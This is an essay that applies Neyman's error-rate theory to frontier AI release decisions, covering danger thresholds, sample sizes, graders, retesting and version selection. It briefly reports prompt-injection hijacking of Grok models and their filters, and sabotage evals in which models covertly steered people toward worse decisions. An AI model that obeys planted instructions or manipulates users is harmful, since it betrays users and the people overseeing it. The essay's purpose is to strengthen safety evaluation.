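# Fixing the Release Rule Before a Frontier AI Safety Evaluation: What Neyman's Error Rates Guarantee

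## Neyman's view of a test, and how a release decision is made

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, test each new model before releasing it. Some of these tests are safety evaluations, which measure what a model can do or tends to do so that the company can judge the risk of releasing it. One might check whether the model can break into a well-defended computer system. After seeing the results, the company must decide whether to release the model, hold it back, or add safeguards first.

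The company can make its release decision after looking at the results, or it can fix a decision rule beforehand that assigns an action to every result the evaluation could produce. Jerzy Neyman (1894–1981), a Polish statistician who spent most of his career at Berkeley, built a theory of testing around such rules. He held that a test is a way of choosing what to do, and that it should be judged by how often it leads to the wrong action, which one can calculate before collecting any data. His examples were vaccines, food additives and rainfall, but a model release poses the same kind of problem, because the company has to act on a noisy measurement of something it cannot observe directly and can err in either direction.

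OpenAI faced the choice in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that, given strong early results, it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability and was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On September 1, *Path to Astra* (2026) classified the model as Critical. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and it now judged them sufficient. It released Astra two days later with the stronger protections in place, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

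The September judgment drew on both test scores and expert assessment. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the score was contaminated because the training data might have included the answers, so it built a new set of 20 recent flaws. It also had experts assess the model's attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. The Critical line is a verbal description, roughly of a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. An outsider cannot tell from that description which scores would have put Astra under the line, and so cannot work out how often the same procedure would clear a model that belonged over it. Neyman's theory sets out what a company must fix in advance to make that calculation possible.

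### Inductive behavior

Neyman (1957), in *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*, examined the last stage of research, where a scientist goes from data to a conclusion. The scientist imagines hypotheses that could explain the data, deduces what each would lead one to observe, and then decides on an action. Most writers called this stage "inductive reasoning". Neyman thought the name was wrong, because the only reasoning in it is the deduction. The final step is a decision, "an act of will", for which he proposed the term "inductive behavior".

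Neyman took an example from R. A. Fisher, who championed inductive reasoning. Fisher had calculated from mouse-breeding data that chance alone would produce departures that large less than one time in 100, and concluded that they were not due to chance. Neyman pointed out that this does not follow, since chance does occasionally produce such results. Fisher had taken a calculated risk. He would presumably design his next experiments as if some types of mice survived better than others, and if they did not, "some unpleasantness" would result. Fisher rejected this whole account of science, and Mayo (1992), in *Did Pearson Reject the Neyman-Pearson Philosophy of Statistics?*, argues that Neyman's collaborator Egon Pearson did not share it either.

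A person can also believe something and still guard against being wrong. Neyman was firmly convinced that his holiday flight would not crash, but he bought accident insurance anyway. Similarly, a lab can believe that a model is harmless and still hold it back because of the consequences if it is wrong.

Let θ stand for the unknown fact (how toxic a vaccine is, how capable a model is), X for the observations, and A for the set of available actions. A decision rule is a function f that gives an action a = f(X) for every possible X. For each possible value of θ, one can calculate the probability that f will lead to each action. Neyman called this set of probabilities the performance characteristic of the rule. For the Salk polio vaccine, he wanted to know how often a rule would prescribe mass vaccination if the vaccine were dangerously toxic, and how often it would prescribe abandoning a vaccine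 that protected 95% of the inoculated children.

Both questions also apply to AI. The danger threshold is the lowest true level of a capability or failure rate at which release would be unacceptable. A false go means releasing a model whose true level is at or above that threshold, and a false no-go means holding back a model whose true level is safely below it.

### The two errors, alpha and power

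One of these errors is usually worse than the other, and in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (1977) Neyman called the worse one the "error of the first kind". The "hypothesis tested", which most textbooks call the null hypothesis, is the one that is wrongly rejected when that error is made. For Neyman, the null hypothesis therefore depends on who stands to lose what, although many people learn that it always means "no effect". When a regulator tests whether a food additive causes cancer, the manufacturer may most want to avoid a false alarm, and so takes "the additive does not cause cancer" as the null hypothesis, while for the person who will eat it the null hypothesis is that it does.

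The null hypothesis is that the model is at or above the danger threshold, and rejecting it means releasing the model. A false go is then an error of the first kind, and a false no-go is an error of the second kind. Alpha is the highest probability of a false go that the rule allows when the model is dangerous. Power is the probability that the rule releases a safe model. It has to be given for a stated level of safety, because a very safe model passes more easily than one just under the threshold, so a rule has one alpha but a curve of power values.

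Neyman and Pearson set an acceptable limit on alpha and then chose the most powerful rule within that limit. For a given amount of data, lowering alpha also lowers power. Neyman complained that researchers often ignored this, and he described a design with an alpha of 0.01 and a power of 0.02 as not worth carrying out. A lab with such a rule would almost never release a dangerous model, but would also hold back 98 of every 100 safe ones.

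### A batch of lamps

In a 1977 paper on the Neyman–Pearson theory, the statistician Allan Birnbaum gave the example of a lamp manufacturer who has to decide whether to market a large batch. The manufacturer tests a sample of 25 lamps and markets the batch if fewer than 3 are defective.

Say that 10% of the lamps in the batch are in fact defective. If he picks his sample at random, each lamp has a 0.1 chance of being bad, and the batch passes when the sample contains 0, 1 or 2 bad lamps. The chances of those three outcomes are:

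- none defective: 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.072
- one defective: 25 × 0.1 × 0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.199
- two defective: 300 × 0.1² × 0.9²³ ≈ 0.266

(There are 25 ways to choose which lamp is the bad one, and 300 ways to choose a bad pair.) They add up to about 0.54, so the rule sends a batch with 10% defectives to market about 54% of the time. The same sum for other batches gives the rule's performance characteristic:

| True share of defective lamps | Chance that the rule markets the batch |
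| --- | --- |
| 1% | 99.8% |
| 2% | 98.7% |
| 5% | 87.3% |
| 10% | 53.7% |
| 20% | 9.8% |
| 30% | 0.9% |

A clerk could fill in this table before anyone has touched a lamp.

How good the rule is depends on which batches the manufacturer must avoid shipping. If batches with 10% or more defective are unacceptable, alpha is 54%. This is the chance of passing a batch with exactly 10% defective, and worse batches pass less often. The rule would be terrible for a product that can hurt people, although it almost never stops a good batch, since its power is 98.7% for batches with 2% defective. The manufacturer could instead require that the sample contain no defectives. A 10% batch would then pass only 7% of the time, but a 2% batch would pass only 60% of the time.

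Now he tests his 25 lamps, finds 2 defective, and ships. The 54% is the long-run share of batches with 10% defectives that the rule passes, not the chance that this batch is bad. That chance also depends on how many bad batches the factory makes. It is zero if the factory never makes a bad batch and 100% if every batch has 10% defectives, but the 54% is the same in both cases. In a reply to Fisher, Neyman (1956) made the general point that probability statements about random variables usually stop being valid once particular observed values replace the variables.

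The tests in Neyman's long run do not have to resemble each other, so a rule's error rate can be useful even to a lab that releases a few models a year and never faces quite the same decision twice. Neyman often heard a version of the opposite view at conferences, and he thought it rested on a mistake. In a long series of unlike tests, each with its own null hypothesis and alpha, the share of wrong rejections among the cases where the null hypothesis is true will be close to the average of the alphas. A hacking evaluation in March and a biology evaluation in October can both belong to the series. The lab gets a limit on how often a policy of using such rules goes wrong, provided that the probability model behind the calculation is adequate, a condition Neyman himself attached.

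### Why the rule has to come first

All of these figures depend on what the manufacturer would have done with results he did not get. The 54% is the sum of the chances of 0, 1 and 2 defectives, because he would have kept the batch back if he had found 3 or more.

If the manufacturer sets no limit in advance, he might test 25 lamps, find 3 defective, and ship because 3 is not many and the customer is waiting. The probability that this way of deciding would ship a batch that is 10% defective depends on what he would have done with other samples. It is 76% if he would have refused to ship at 4 defective lamps, 90% if he would have shipped at 4 but not 5, and 100% if he would have shipped whatever he saw. The record is the same in all three cases, so nobody can tell from it which figure is right. The manufacturer probably doesn't know either, because he never had to decide what to do with 4 defective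 lamps.

He may have been honest, and he may even have been right to ship, but the test's error rate no longer applies to his decision. The same is true for a lab that sees its model score 61% on a dangerous task and only then argues that the danger begins at 65%.

Early in the twentieth century, the French mathematician Émile Borel insisted that one must choose the criterion for testing a hypothesis before examining the results. Neyman credited Borel's remarks with inspiring his own work with Pearson.

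### From evaluation to release

Most frontier developers now follow roughly the same path to a release. It starts with a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards and release decisions. The research organization METR counted twelve companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine define capability thresholds, and nine state conditions for halting a deployment. California law requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

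The company then tests the model, often in several versions. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic generally evaluates multiple snapshots saved during training and bases its final judgment on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Staff write up the results for an internal review, executives decide whether to release the model, and the company publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, alongside the release.

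Parts of this already look like a decision rule. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still described in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach, automated tests come with "indicative thresholds", scores the company has chosen in advance as signs of a dangerous capability. But a score above the threshold does not settle anything by itself. An internal advisory group reads the results, applies "holistic judgment" to all the evidence, and may ask for deeper investigation. It then makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. In Neyman's terms, the company has fixed some cut-offs, the observed scores at which a rule switches from one action to another. It has not fixed the function that leads from results to release, so there is no performance characteristic to calculate.

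There is a serious case for judgment, because scores can mislead, as OpenAI feared its perfect ExploitBench result might, and a company that followed a number blindly would act on the error. This is a reason to choose each rule carefully, which a lab can do before the data arrive. Neyman disliked mechanical rules too, and criticized Fisher for applying the same 1% level to every problem without asking how serious a mistake would be. A rule also doesn't have to force an immediate yes or no. When Neyman listed the actions open to him in his own work on galaxies, one was to try a better model of the measurement errors and collect more data. A lab could similarly write into its rule that, if there are signs of contamination, it will rerun the test on fresh tasks and apply the cut-off to the new score. It could also include the advisory group's deeper investigation, if it specified beforehand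 which results would trigger the investigation and what would follow from each outcome.

### What a lab can register

Pre-registration means recording the design, the analysis and the decision rule, with a date that others can verify, before anyone sees the results. People use the word loosely, so a lab could claim to have pre-registered an evaluation after recording much less.

The lab might register a prediction that the model will solve about 20 of them. This is a useful check on how well the lab understands its model, but it doesn't commit the lab to a decision, so the lab could still release the model if it solved 45.

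A lab might register its analysis beforehand, listing the tasks and stating how many attempts the model gets at each, which tools it may use, what counts as solving a task and what happens to runs that crash. Nobody could then change the score after seeing it, but the lab could still decide afterwards what a score of 45 means.

Or it might register a decision rule: release if the model solves fewer than 30 tasks, and otherwise hold it back. Only the rule gives the lab an alpha and a power, and only if the lab has also fixed the analysis. Suppose the lamp manufacturer has written down "fewer than 3 defective" but not what counts as defective, and his sample has 2 dead lamps and 1 that flickers. If he decides only then whether a flickering lamp is defective, he is choosing his cut-off after seeing the result, even though the written number has not changed.

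## Setting up the test: which error to limit, where to cut, how many trials

Suppose a lab has trained a model to refuse requests for help with ransomware attacks, and wants a rule for deciding whether the refusals are reliable enough for release. The lab will send the model test requests and count a failure whenever the model gives real help. It considers a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or more unacceptable, so 1 in 1,000 is its danger threshold. It still has to decide which hypothesis the data must overturn, how many failures it will accept, and how many requests to send.

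### Who has to prove what

The lab could take "the model is safe" as its null hypothesis and hold the model back only if the results would be surprising for a model that fails once in 1,000 requests. If the lab sends 100 requests, such a model would fail at least once about 9.5% of the time, so at a 5% level a single failure does not stop the release. Two failures do, because such a model would fail two or more times only 0.5% of the time. A much worse model, which fails once in every 100 requests, would have at most one failure, and so be released, 74% of the time.

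With only 10 requests, one failure stops the release, but the bad model passes 90% of the time. A lab that sends no requests always releases. Under this null hypothesis, a lab can make a release more likely by testing less.

If the null hypothesis is instead "the model is dangerous", the lab releases the model only if the results would be surprising for one that fails once in 1,000 requests. With 100 requests, no result is good enough, because a model right at the danger threshold gets a perfect record about 90% of the time. The lab has to run a much larger test before it can release the model, and it is also the party that can pay for one.

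Medical researchers had the same problem showing that a new drug was about as good as an old one. The usual null hypothesis in a drug trial is that the two work equally well. A small trial will often fail to reject it, and a careless reader may take that as proof that the new drug is as good. In a non-inferiority trial, the researchers choose a margin beforehand, for instance a cure rate 10 percentage points lower, and take as their null hypothesis that the new drug is worse by at least that much. If the trial is too small, it will often fail to reject this hypothesis, and the researchers then can't claim that the new drug is about as good.

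A known weakness of non-inferiority trials is that sloppy work helps the drug pass. If patients in both groups stop taking their pills, the groups will look alike. Similarly, a lab that tries only feebly to provoke failures will see few of them, and running more trials does not fix this.

If each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, and then becomes the standard for the next, the drugs can also get steadily worse without any trial failing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the same danger in AI. Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds relative to some baseline, which may be the company's own previous model or a competitor's. Total risk can then rise with every release while each comparison looks acceptable.

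A comparison with no stated margin is weaker still. In the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI judged that with safeguards the model did not pose significantly more risk than earlier generations. Yet malicious instructions planted in the model's tools hijacked it in 33% of attempts, compared with at most 5% in the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). The two set-ups may have differed, but nobody can check the judgment because xAI never stated how large an increase it would have counted as significant.

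In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic committed to demonstrating that its models lack "Red Line Capabilities", which are too risky to store or deploy under its security practices at the time. This commitment fits the null hypothesis that a model is dangerous. Under that wording, a test that finds no such capabilities because it was too small does not meet the commitment.

This choice means the lab will hold back some safe models, and users will lose the benefits of those models. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, add that people may stop trusting evaluations that are too strict, and then ignore them when a real risk appears. If a lab has made a small change to a well-tested model and can withdraw it within an hour, it might reasonably start from the hypothesis that the model is safe. That starting point is much harder to defend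 for a capability that could kill many people before anyone notices.

Testing in two stages can reduce the number of safe models that are wrongly held back. Anthropic's *Third-party testing* proposes a fast automated test that leans towards avoiding false negatives, followed by a more thorough test, probably led by human experts, of any model that the first test flags. The second test gives every flagged model another chance to pass, including dangerous ones, so the lab has to calculate the false-go rate for both stages together.

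### From unacceptable harm to a danger threshold

So far the figure of 1 in 1,000 has been arbitrary. Older safety-critical industries base such figures on harm. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly set capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these thresholds are proxies for risk and don't express it directly. A capability threshold marks the point where a harm becomes possible, but doesn't specify how likely the harm is.

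Duvenaud (2024) described in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* how he and a team at Anthropic tried to set defensible thresholds. They had a separate test for each skill, and tried to define when hacking became worrying by combining levels of hacking ability, planning and social engineering. The combinations "became really a big mess", and the team felt it could not defend them. After months of work it had four new tests of sabotage, which measured, for example, whether a model could steer a person into a bad decision without arousing suspicion. The models did lead people to make worse decisions, but people also found them somewhat more suspicious. Duvenaud admitted that this still didn't tell the team where to put a threshold.

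He was happier with another part of the work. The team gathered statistics on single interactions, simulated the hundreds of thousands that a year-long deployment would involve, and used the results to work out what the thresholds should be.

The lab in the ransomware example can do a crude version of this. Suppose it expects 20,000 requests a year from people who intend an attack, and estimates that one answered request in ten leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. If it would accept two such attacks a year, the highest acceptable failure rate p satisfies 20,000 × p × 0.1 = 2, so p = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

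The first two inputs are estimates that better data could correct. If traffic turns out to be ten times higher, the danger threshold falls to 1 in 10,000. But no amount of data can settle whether two attacks a year are acceptable and three are not. That depends on how much the harm matters compared with the good the model does, and the people whose files get encrypted are mostly not the people who profit from the release. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents and manufacturers must comply, while AI companies mostly choose their own limits.

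Gekker and colleagues ask that a threshold be reasonably convenient to measure, correspond strongly to the threat, and let experts agree from the results whether the model has crossed it. They also want people to debate the threshold while designing the test. They prefer capability thresholds to risk thresholds because experts can settle more easily whether a model can do something than how much harm would follow. The ransomware lab can get some of the benefits of both by using the risk calculation to choose its threshold and then testing only the failure rate.

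The test should probably also leave a safety margin. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one, to allow for problems such as weak testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people get around. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave it out. The simplest way to include a margin is to lower the danger threshold, for instance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The calculations below use 1 in 1,000 and allow only for chance.

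### Counting the trials

The strictest rule is to release only if the model never fails. If its true failure rate is p, it gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The lab wants this to be at most alpha when p is at the danger threshold, which is the hardest case, because worse models pass less often. So it needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ alpha

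Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(alpha) / ln(1 − p)

With alpha at 5% and p at 0.001, this is −2.9957 / −0.0010005 ≈ 2,994.2. The lab needs 2,995 trials.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is very close to −3, so n ≈ 3/p. Statisticians call this shortcut the "rule of three". It also works in reverse. If a model has not failed in n trials, the lab can rule out failure rates above about 3/n at the 5% level. Zero failures in 100 trials rules out rates above about 3%. The shortcut is slightly off for very small samples, so the exact formula is better there. For example, OpenAI tested Astra on a fresh set of 20 software flaws. Had Astra exploited none of them, the exact formula would have let OpenAI rule out only success rates above about 14%.

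By the rule of three, showing that an aircraft meets the aviation standard would take 3 billion flight-hours without a catastrophe. Nobody tests an aircraft that way. Engineers measure the failure rates of parts and combine them in a model of how the parts fail together. Similarly, an AI lab worried about a very rare catastrophe has to test for a more frequent event that could lead to it, such as a failed refusal, and argue for the link between the two.

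With 2,995 trials, a dangerous model has at most a 5% chance of passing. A safe model that fails once in 10,000 requests, a tenth of the danger threshold, passes with probability 0.9999²⁹⁹⁵, or about 74%. The lab would hold back roughly one in four models of this quality, because a single failure is enough to fail the test.

It can do better by running more trials and tolerating a failure. As with the lamps, the lab adds the chances of no failures and of exactly one:

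(1 − p)ⁿ + n p (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

If the rule allows one failure and p is 0.001, the chance that a bad model passes drops to 5% at about 4,742 trials. The good model then passes about 92% of the time. Allowing two failures raises the good model's pass rate to 97%, but it takes about 6,294 trials to keep the bad model's at 5%.

| True failure rate | Passes with 0 failures in 2,995 | Passes with at most 1 in 4,742 | Passes with at most 2 in 6,294 |
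| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 31% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

All three rules give the same protection against a model right at the danger threshold. The extra trials increase the test's power. Whether they are worth running depends on how good the lab thinks its model is. If it expects a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the smallest test is nearly always enough, while a model at 1 in 2,000 will probably fail all three. The lab has to choose a rule before it starts. If it begins with 2,995 trials, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4,742, it has given a dangerous model two chances to pass, which raises the false-go rate above 5%.

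The lab could also ask for more protection by setting alpha at 1%. With no failures allowed, this takes 4,603 trials, and the model that fails once in 10,000 requests then passes only 63% of the time.

The cut-off has to be stricter than the danger threshold, because a model's observed failure rate can fall below its true rate by chance. Two failures in 6,294 trials is an observed rate of 0.03%, against a danger threshold of 0.1%. If the lab released any model with an observed rate below 1 in 1,000, it would accept 0, 1 or 2 failures in 3,000 trials, and a model exactly at the danger threshold would pass 42% of the time. Running more trials under that rule would not help, because the pass rate climbs towards 50% as the test grows. More trials do allow the lab to set a cut-off closer to the threshold. With 100,000 trials, it could accept about 83 failures, or 0.083%, and keep alpha at 5%.

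With enough data, the choice of null hypothesis also matters less. Suppose a different lab starts from the null hypothesis that its model fails no more than once in 10,000 requests, runs 6,294 trials, and holds the model back if the result rejects that hypothesis at the 5% level. It would hold the model back at three failures or more, which is the same rule as in the last column of the table, even though the two labs disagree about what needs to be proved. The choice matters most when a lab can run only dozens of trials because each one takes hours of computing or an expert's afternoon.

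An outsider who wants to apply any of these rules needs the counts. xAI tests refusals on several thousand harmful prompts, and for Grok 4.20 it reported a violation rate of 0.00. Because that figure is rounded to two decimals, the unrounded rate could be anything up to 0.5%. If there were 3,000 prompts, the model might have failed on none or on 14, and the ransomware lab would release only in the first case.

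### Prompts that repeat each other and graders that make mistakes

The formula assumes independent trials, but test prompts often are not independent, because the lab has produced many of them from the same original. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), for instance, describes a refusal test with harmful queries in English and translations into five other languages.

Suppose the ransomware lab does this with 500 queries, which gives it 3,000 prompts, slightly more than it needs. If the model treats all six versions of a query alike, the lab has effectively run only 500 trials. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests then has a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of a perfect record, so the lab's alpha is 61% rather than the 5% it assumes.

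Usually the versions overlap only partly. Survey statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With six versions and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3.5, so 3,000 prompts carry about as much information as 857 independent ones. The formula is meant for the precision of an estimated average, so it is only a rough guide for a rule about a handful of rare failures. The lab also needs a value for ρ, and a model that almost never fails provides hardly any data on whether its failures tend to occur in the same group.

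The lab can avoid the problem by writing 2,995 different queries and sending each one once, in a randomly chosen language. The trials are then independent, as long as the queries are not variations on a few templates. Alternatively, the lab can send all six versions of every query and count the query as failed if any version fails. This also keeps the false-go rate at or below 5%, whatever the correlation between versions, because a query fails at least as often as its average version. But it gives a good model six chances to fail on every query. If the failures are independent, the model that fails once in 10,000 requests passes only 17% of the time.

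Labs usually have another model grade the thousands of replies, because there are too many to read by hand. Graders make two kinds of mistake. First, they miss failures. If the ransomware lab's grader misses one failure in five, a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 appears to have a rate of 0.8 in 1,000, and it passes the 2,995-trial test 9% of the time instead of 5%. The lab can bring alpha back to 5% by running 3,744 trials, if it knows the miss rate. It has to estimate that rate by giving the grader replies that people have already identified as failures, and the estimate will be uncertain.

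The grader can also flag harmless replies. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, it produces about three false alarms in 2,995 trials, so almost every model fails the test. The model that fails once in 10,000 requests passes 4% of the time instead of 74%. A lab that wants to test for rare failures therefore needs either an extremely accurate grader or people to check the flagged replies, which takes little work because there will be only a few. As with the flickering lamp, the rule needs to define doubtful replies from the start.

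### A published limit and the scores against it

Most developers have never published a number that could serve as a danger threshold or a cut-off, but xAI, which makes the Grok models, has. Its August 2025 framework (xAI, 2025) promised quantitative thresholds, and the December 2025 version (xAI, 2025) sets two conditions for deployment. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate must be less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions. For each question, the tester gives the model a reason to lie, asks it separately what it believes, and counts a lie if the two answers contradict each other.

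As written, the second condition applies to the observed score, so a model that scores 49% meets it. But 1,000 questions are only a sample of the situations in which a model might lie. If the limit is meant to cover the model's behavior more widely, 50% is the danger threshold for the true rate, and the cut-off for the observed score should be lower. The null hypothesis is then that the true rate is 50% or more. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would tell 500 lies on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 15.8. To keep alpha at 5%, xAI could release the model only if it told 473 lies or fewer. Releasing it at any count below 500 would give an alpha of about 49%.

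xAI published scores for several models in 2025, in the Grok 4.1 card, in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and in xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025). The last column below assumes 1,000 independent questions each time.

| Model | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Chance of a score this low if the true rate were 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 43% | under 0.001% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | over the limit |
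| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | 3% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | over the limit |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% | 0.6% |

Grok 4 was under the limit by far more than sampling error. Grok 4.1 with reasoning was not clearly under it, since a model exactly at the limit would do at least as well more than a quarter of the time. Grok 4 Fast with reasoning passed narrowly at 47%, but it would fail if the questions overlapped enough to double the variance, because the cut-off would fall to about 46%.

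Two of the scores were over the limit. xAI said the result for Grok Code Fast 1 did not raise serious concerns because the model was meant for coding and few people would use it as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, objected that the condition in the August framework had no exception for a model's intended use. For Grok 4 Fast without reasoning, xAI found that adding an instruction to be truthful would lower the rate from 63% to 54%, which is still over the limit. The system prompt it deployed did not include that instruction. xAI recommended that developers who cared about truthfulness add it and keep reasoning switched on.

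The biology and chemistry limit is harder to check. The nearest figure in the Grok 4.1 card is for an input filter, which let through 3% of restricted biology queries. That is under the limit of 1 in 20, but xAI did not give the number of queries, and an observed 3% rules out a true rate of 5% only if there were at least roughly 370 independent queries. When the testers added prompt injections, text meant to trick the filter, the filter let through 20%. The condition does not mention such attacks, so one can read that result as a failure, at four times the limit, or as irrelevant.

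The LessWrong post also argued that the limits were nearly meaningless, because meeting them was little evidence of safety. That seems right for the honesty limit. This limit is convenient to measure and easy to resolve, but xAI did not link the figure of one half to any harm, and it is hard to think of a harm that becomes acceptable when a model under pressure lies 49% of the time. Still, because xAI published a number, outsiders could see that two scores exceeded it and calculate that a third was too close to call.

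By April 2026 sampling error was no longer a problem. Grok 4.20 scored 27% on a modified version of MASK. xAI did not say how many questions it used, but about 20 would have been enough to put that score clearly below 50%.

The framework that took effect on June 30, 2026 (xAI, 2026) no longer gives a figure for either limit. xAI will release a model if the risks are acceptable after "a margin of security", and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Grok 4.6 followed in August with a dishonesty rate of 1.9%, which cannot be compared with the older scores because the version of MASK used no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. xAI also reported that the model was below the framework's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses). It published the model's scores, including 67.4% on a test of practical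 virology, but the framework does not state what score would have been too high.

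## Many tests, repeated looks and several versions of the model

The calculations so far assume that a lab tests one model once and then acts on the result. In practice, a lab runs many evaluations, looks at the results as they come in, fixes problems, tests again, and often chooses among several versions of the model. Any of these practices can raise the chance of releasing a dangerous model far above the 5% alpha set for a single test.

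### Retesting until a pass

Suppose the ransomware lab's model is exactly at the danger threshold and fails on average once in 1,000 requests. It has a 5% chance of passing the test by getting through 2,995 requests without a failure. If it doesn't pass, the lab may decide that something was wrong with the prompts, write new ones and try again. The chance of failing all five of five independent tests is 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, so the model has about a 23% chance of release within five attempts and a better than even chance within 14.

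If retraining the model between attempts leaves it as dangerous as before, each attempt gives it another 5% chance of passing, so five useless fixes also give it a 23% chance of passing at least once.

Some retests are legitimate, because graders break and servers crash. Drug manufacturers have the same problem when a batch fails its release test. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) tells them to investigate every such result and to attribute it to laboratory error only if the investigation clearly establishes one. An AI lab could adopt the same standard, but it would also have to look for errors just as hard when the model passes. Otherwise, it would correct only the mistakes that go against release.

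### Looking at results as they arrive

A lab can also raise its false-go rate by checking a single test repeatedly as it runs. The ransomware lab had three possible rules, each with an alpha of 5%: no failures in 2,995 trials, at most one in 4,742, or at most two in 6,294. If it starts with the smallest test and extends it to the next size whenever the model doesn't pass, a model at the danger threshold has a 5.0% chance of passing at the first look. The model can also pass at the second look if it has one failure in the first 2,995 trials and none in the next 1,747, which adds about 2.6% (15.0% × 17.4%). The false-go rate is therefore 7.6% after two looks, and a similar calculation gives 9.4% after three.

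In the standard textbook case, a two-sided test of an average, five equally spaced looks at a nominal 5% level give a false rejection about 14% of the time. This is lower than the 23% for five separate tests because each look includes the data from the earlier ones. But the rate keeps rising with more looks. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who checks an ordinary p-value continuously, with no limit on the data, is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

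Statisticians call this optional stopping. It affects how often a lab releases dangerous models, although some statisticians think it should not affect what one concludes from the data.

### Picking the best of several versions

Toward the end of training, a lab usually has several candidate versions of the model that differ in their settings or in when the lab saved them. If the lab tests five equally dangerous versions, each on separate prompts, and releases one that passes, the false-go rate is again about 23%.

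Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, shows how much luck such a choice can involve. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. Singh, Nan and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

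Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so testing 27 of them carries less risk of a chance error than testing 27 independent models. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related versions need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, an evaluator would have to test each version at a level of about 1% when correcting for 5 independent versions, or 0.27% when correcting for 19.

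Evaluators can easily overestimate how similar versions of a model are. In one family of models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 between versions when they pooled all the test questions, but only 0.46 for the score that determined the ranking. That score gave equal weight to a large test and a small one. Most of its random variation came from the small test, on which the versions differed more.

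Selection also inflates the winner's score. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored higher on a small set of questions. In a pre-registered study, the final score on 16 selection questions was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

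The lab can avoid the problem by using one set of prompts to choose a version and then testing only that version on fresh prompts. The second test needs no correction, however many versions the lab tried, but it has to be large enough. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions removed the average bias from a reported gain but left a typical error of about 6 points.

### When the model must pass every test

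Labs test for several dangers, such as hacking, biological weapons and sabotage, and the effect on alpha depends on how the release rule combines the results. According to FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), if a drug company can claim success when its drug passes the test for any one of ten independent outcomes, and each test has a 2.5% chance of a false positive, a useless drug succeeds about 22% of the time.

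A release rule normally requires the model to pass every test, which statisticians call an intersection-union test. The null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous in at least one respect. If it is dangerous at hacking, it has at most a 5% chance of passing the hacking test, and it can't be more likely to pass all the tests than to pass that one. Alpha therefore stays at 5% or below without any correction, no matter how many tests there are or how correlated their results are. Hogan Lovells' *FDA explains how to use secondary endpoints in clinical trials* notes that a drug company that must succeed on every outcome likewise does not have to adjust for the number of outcomes.

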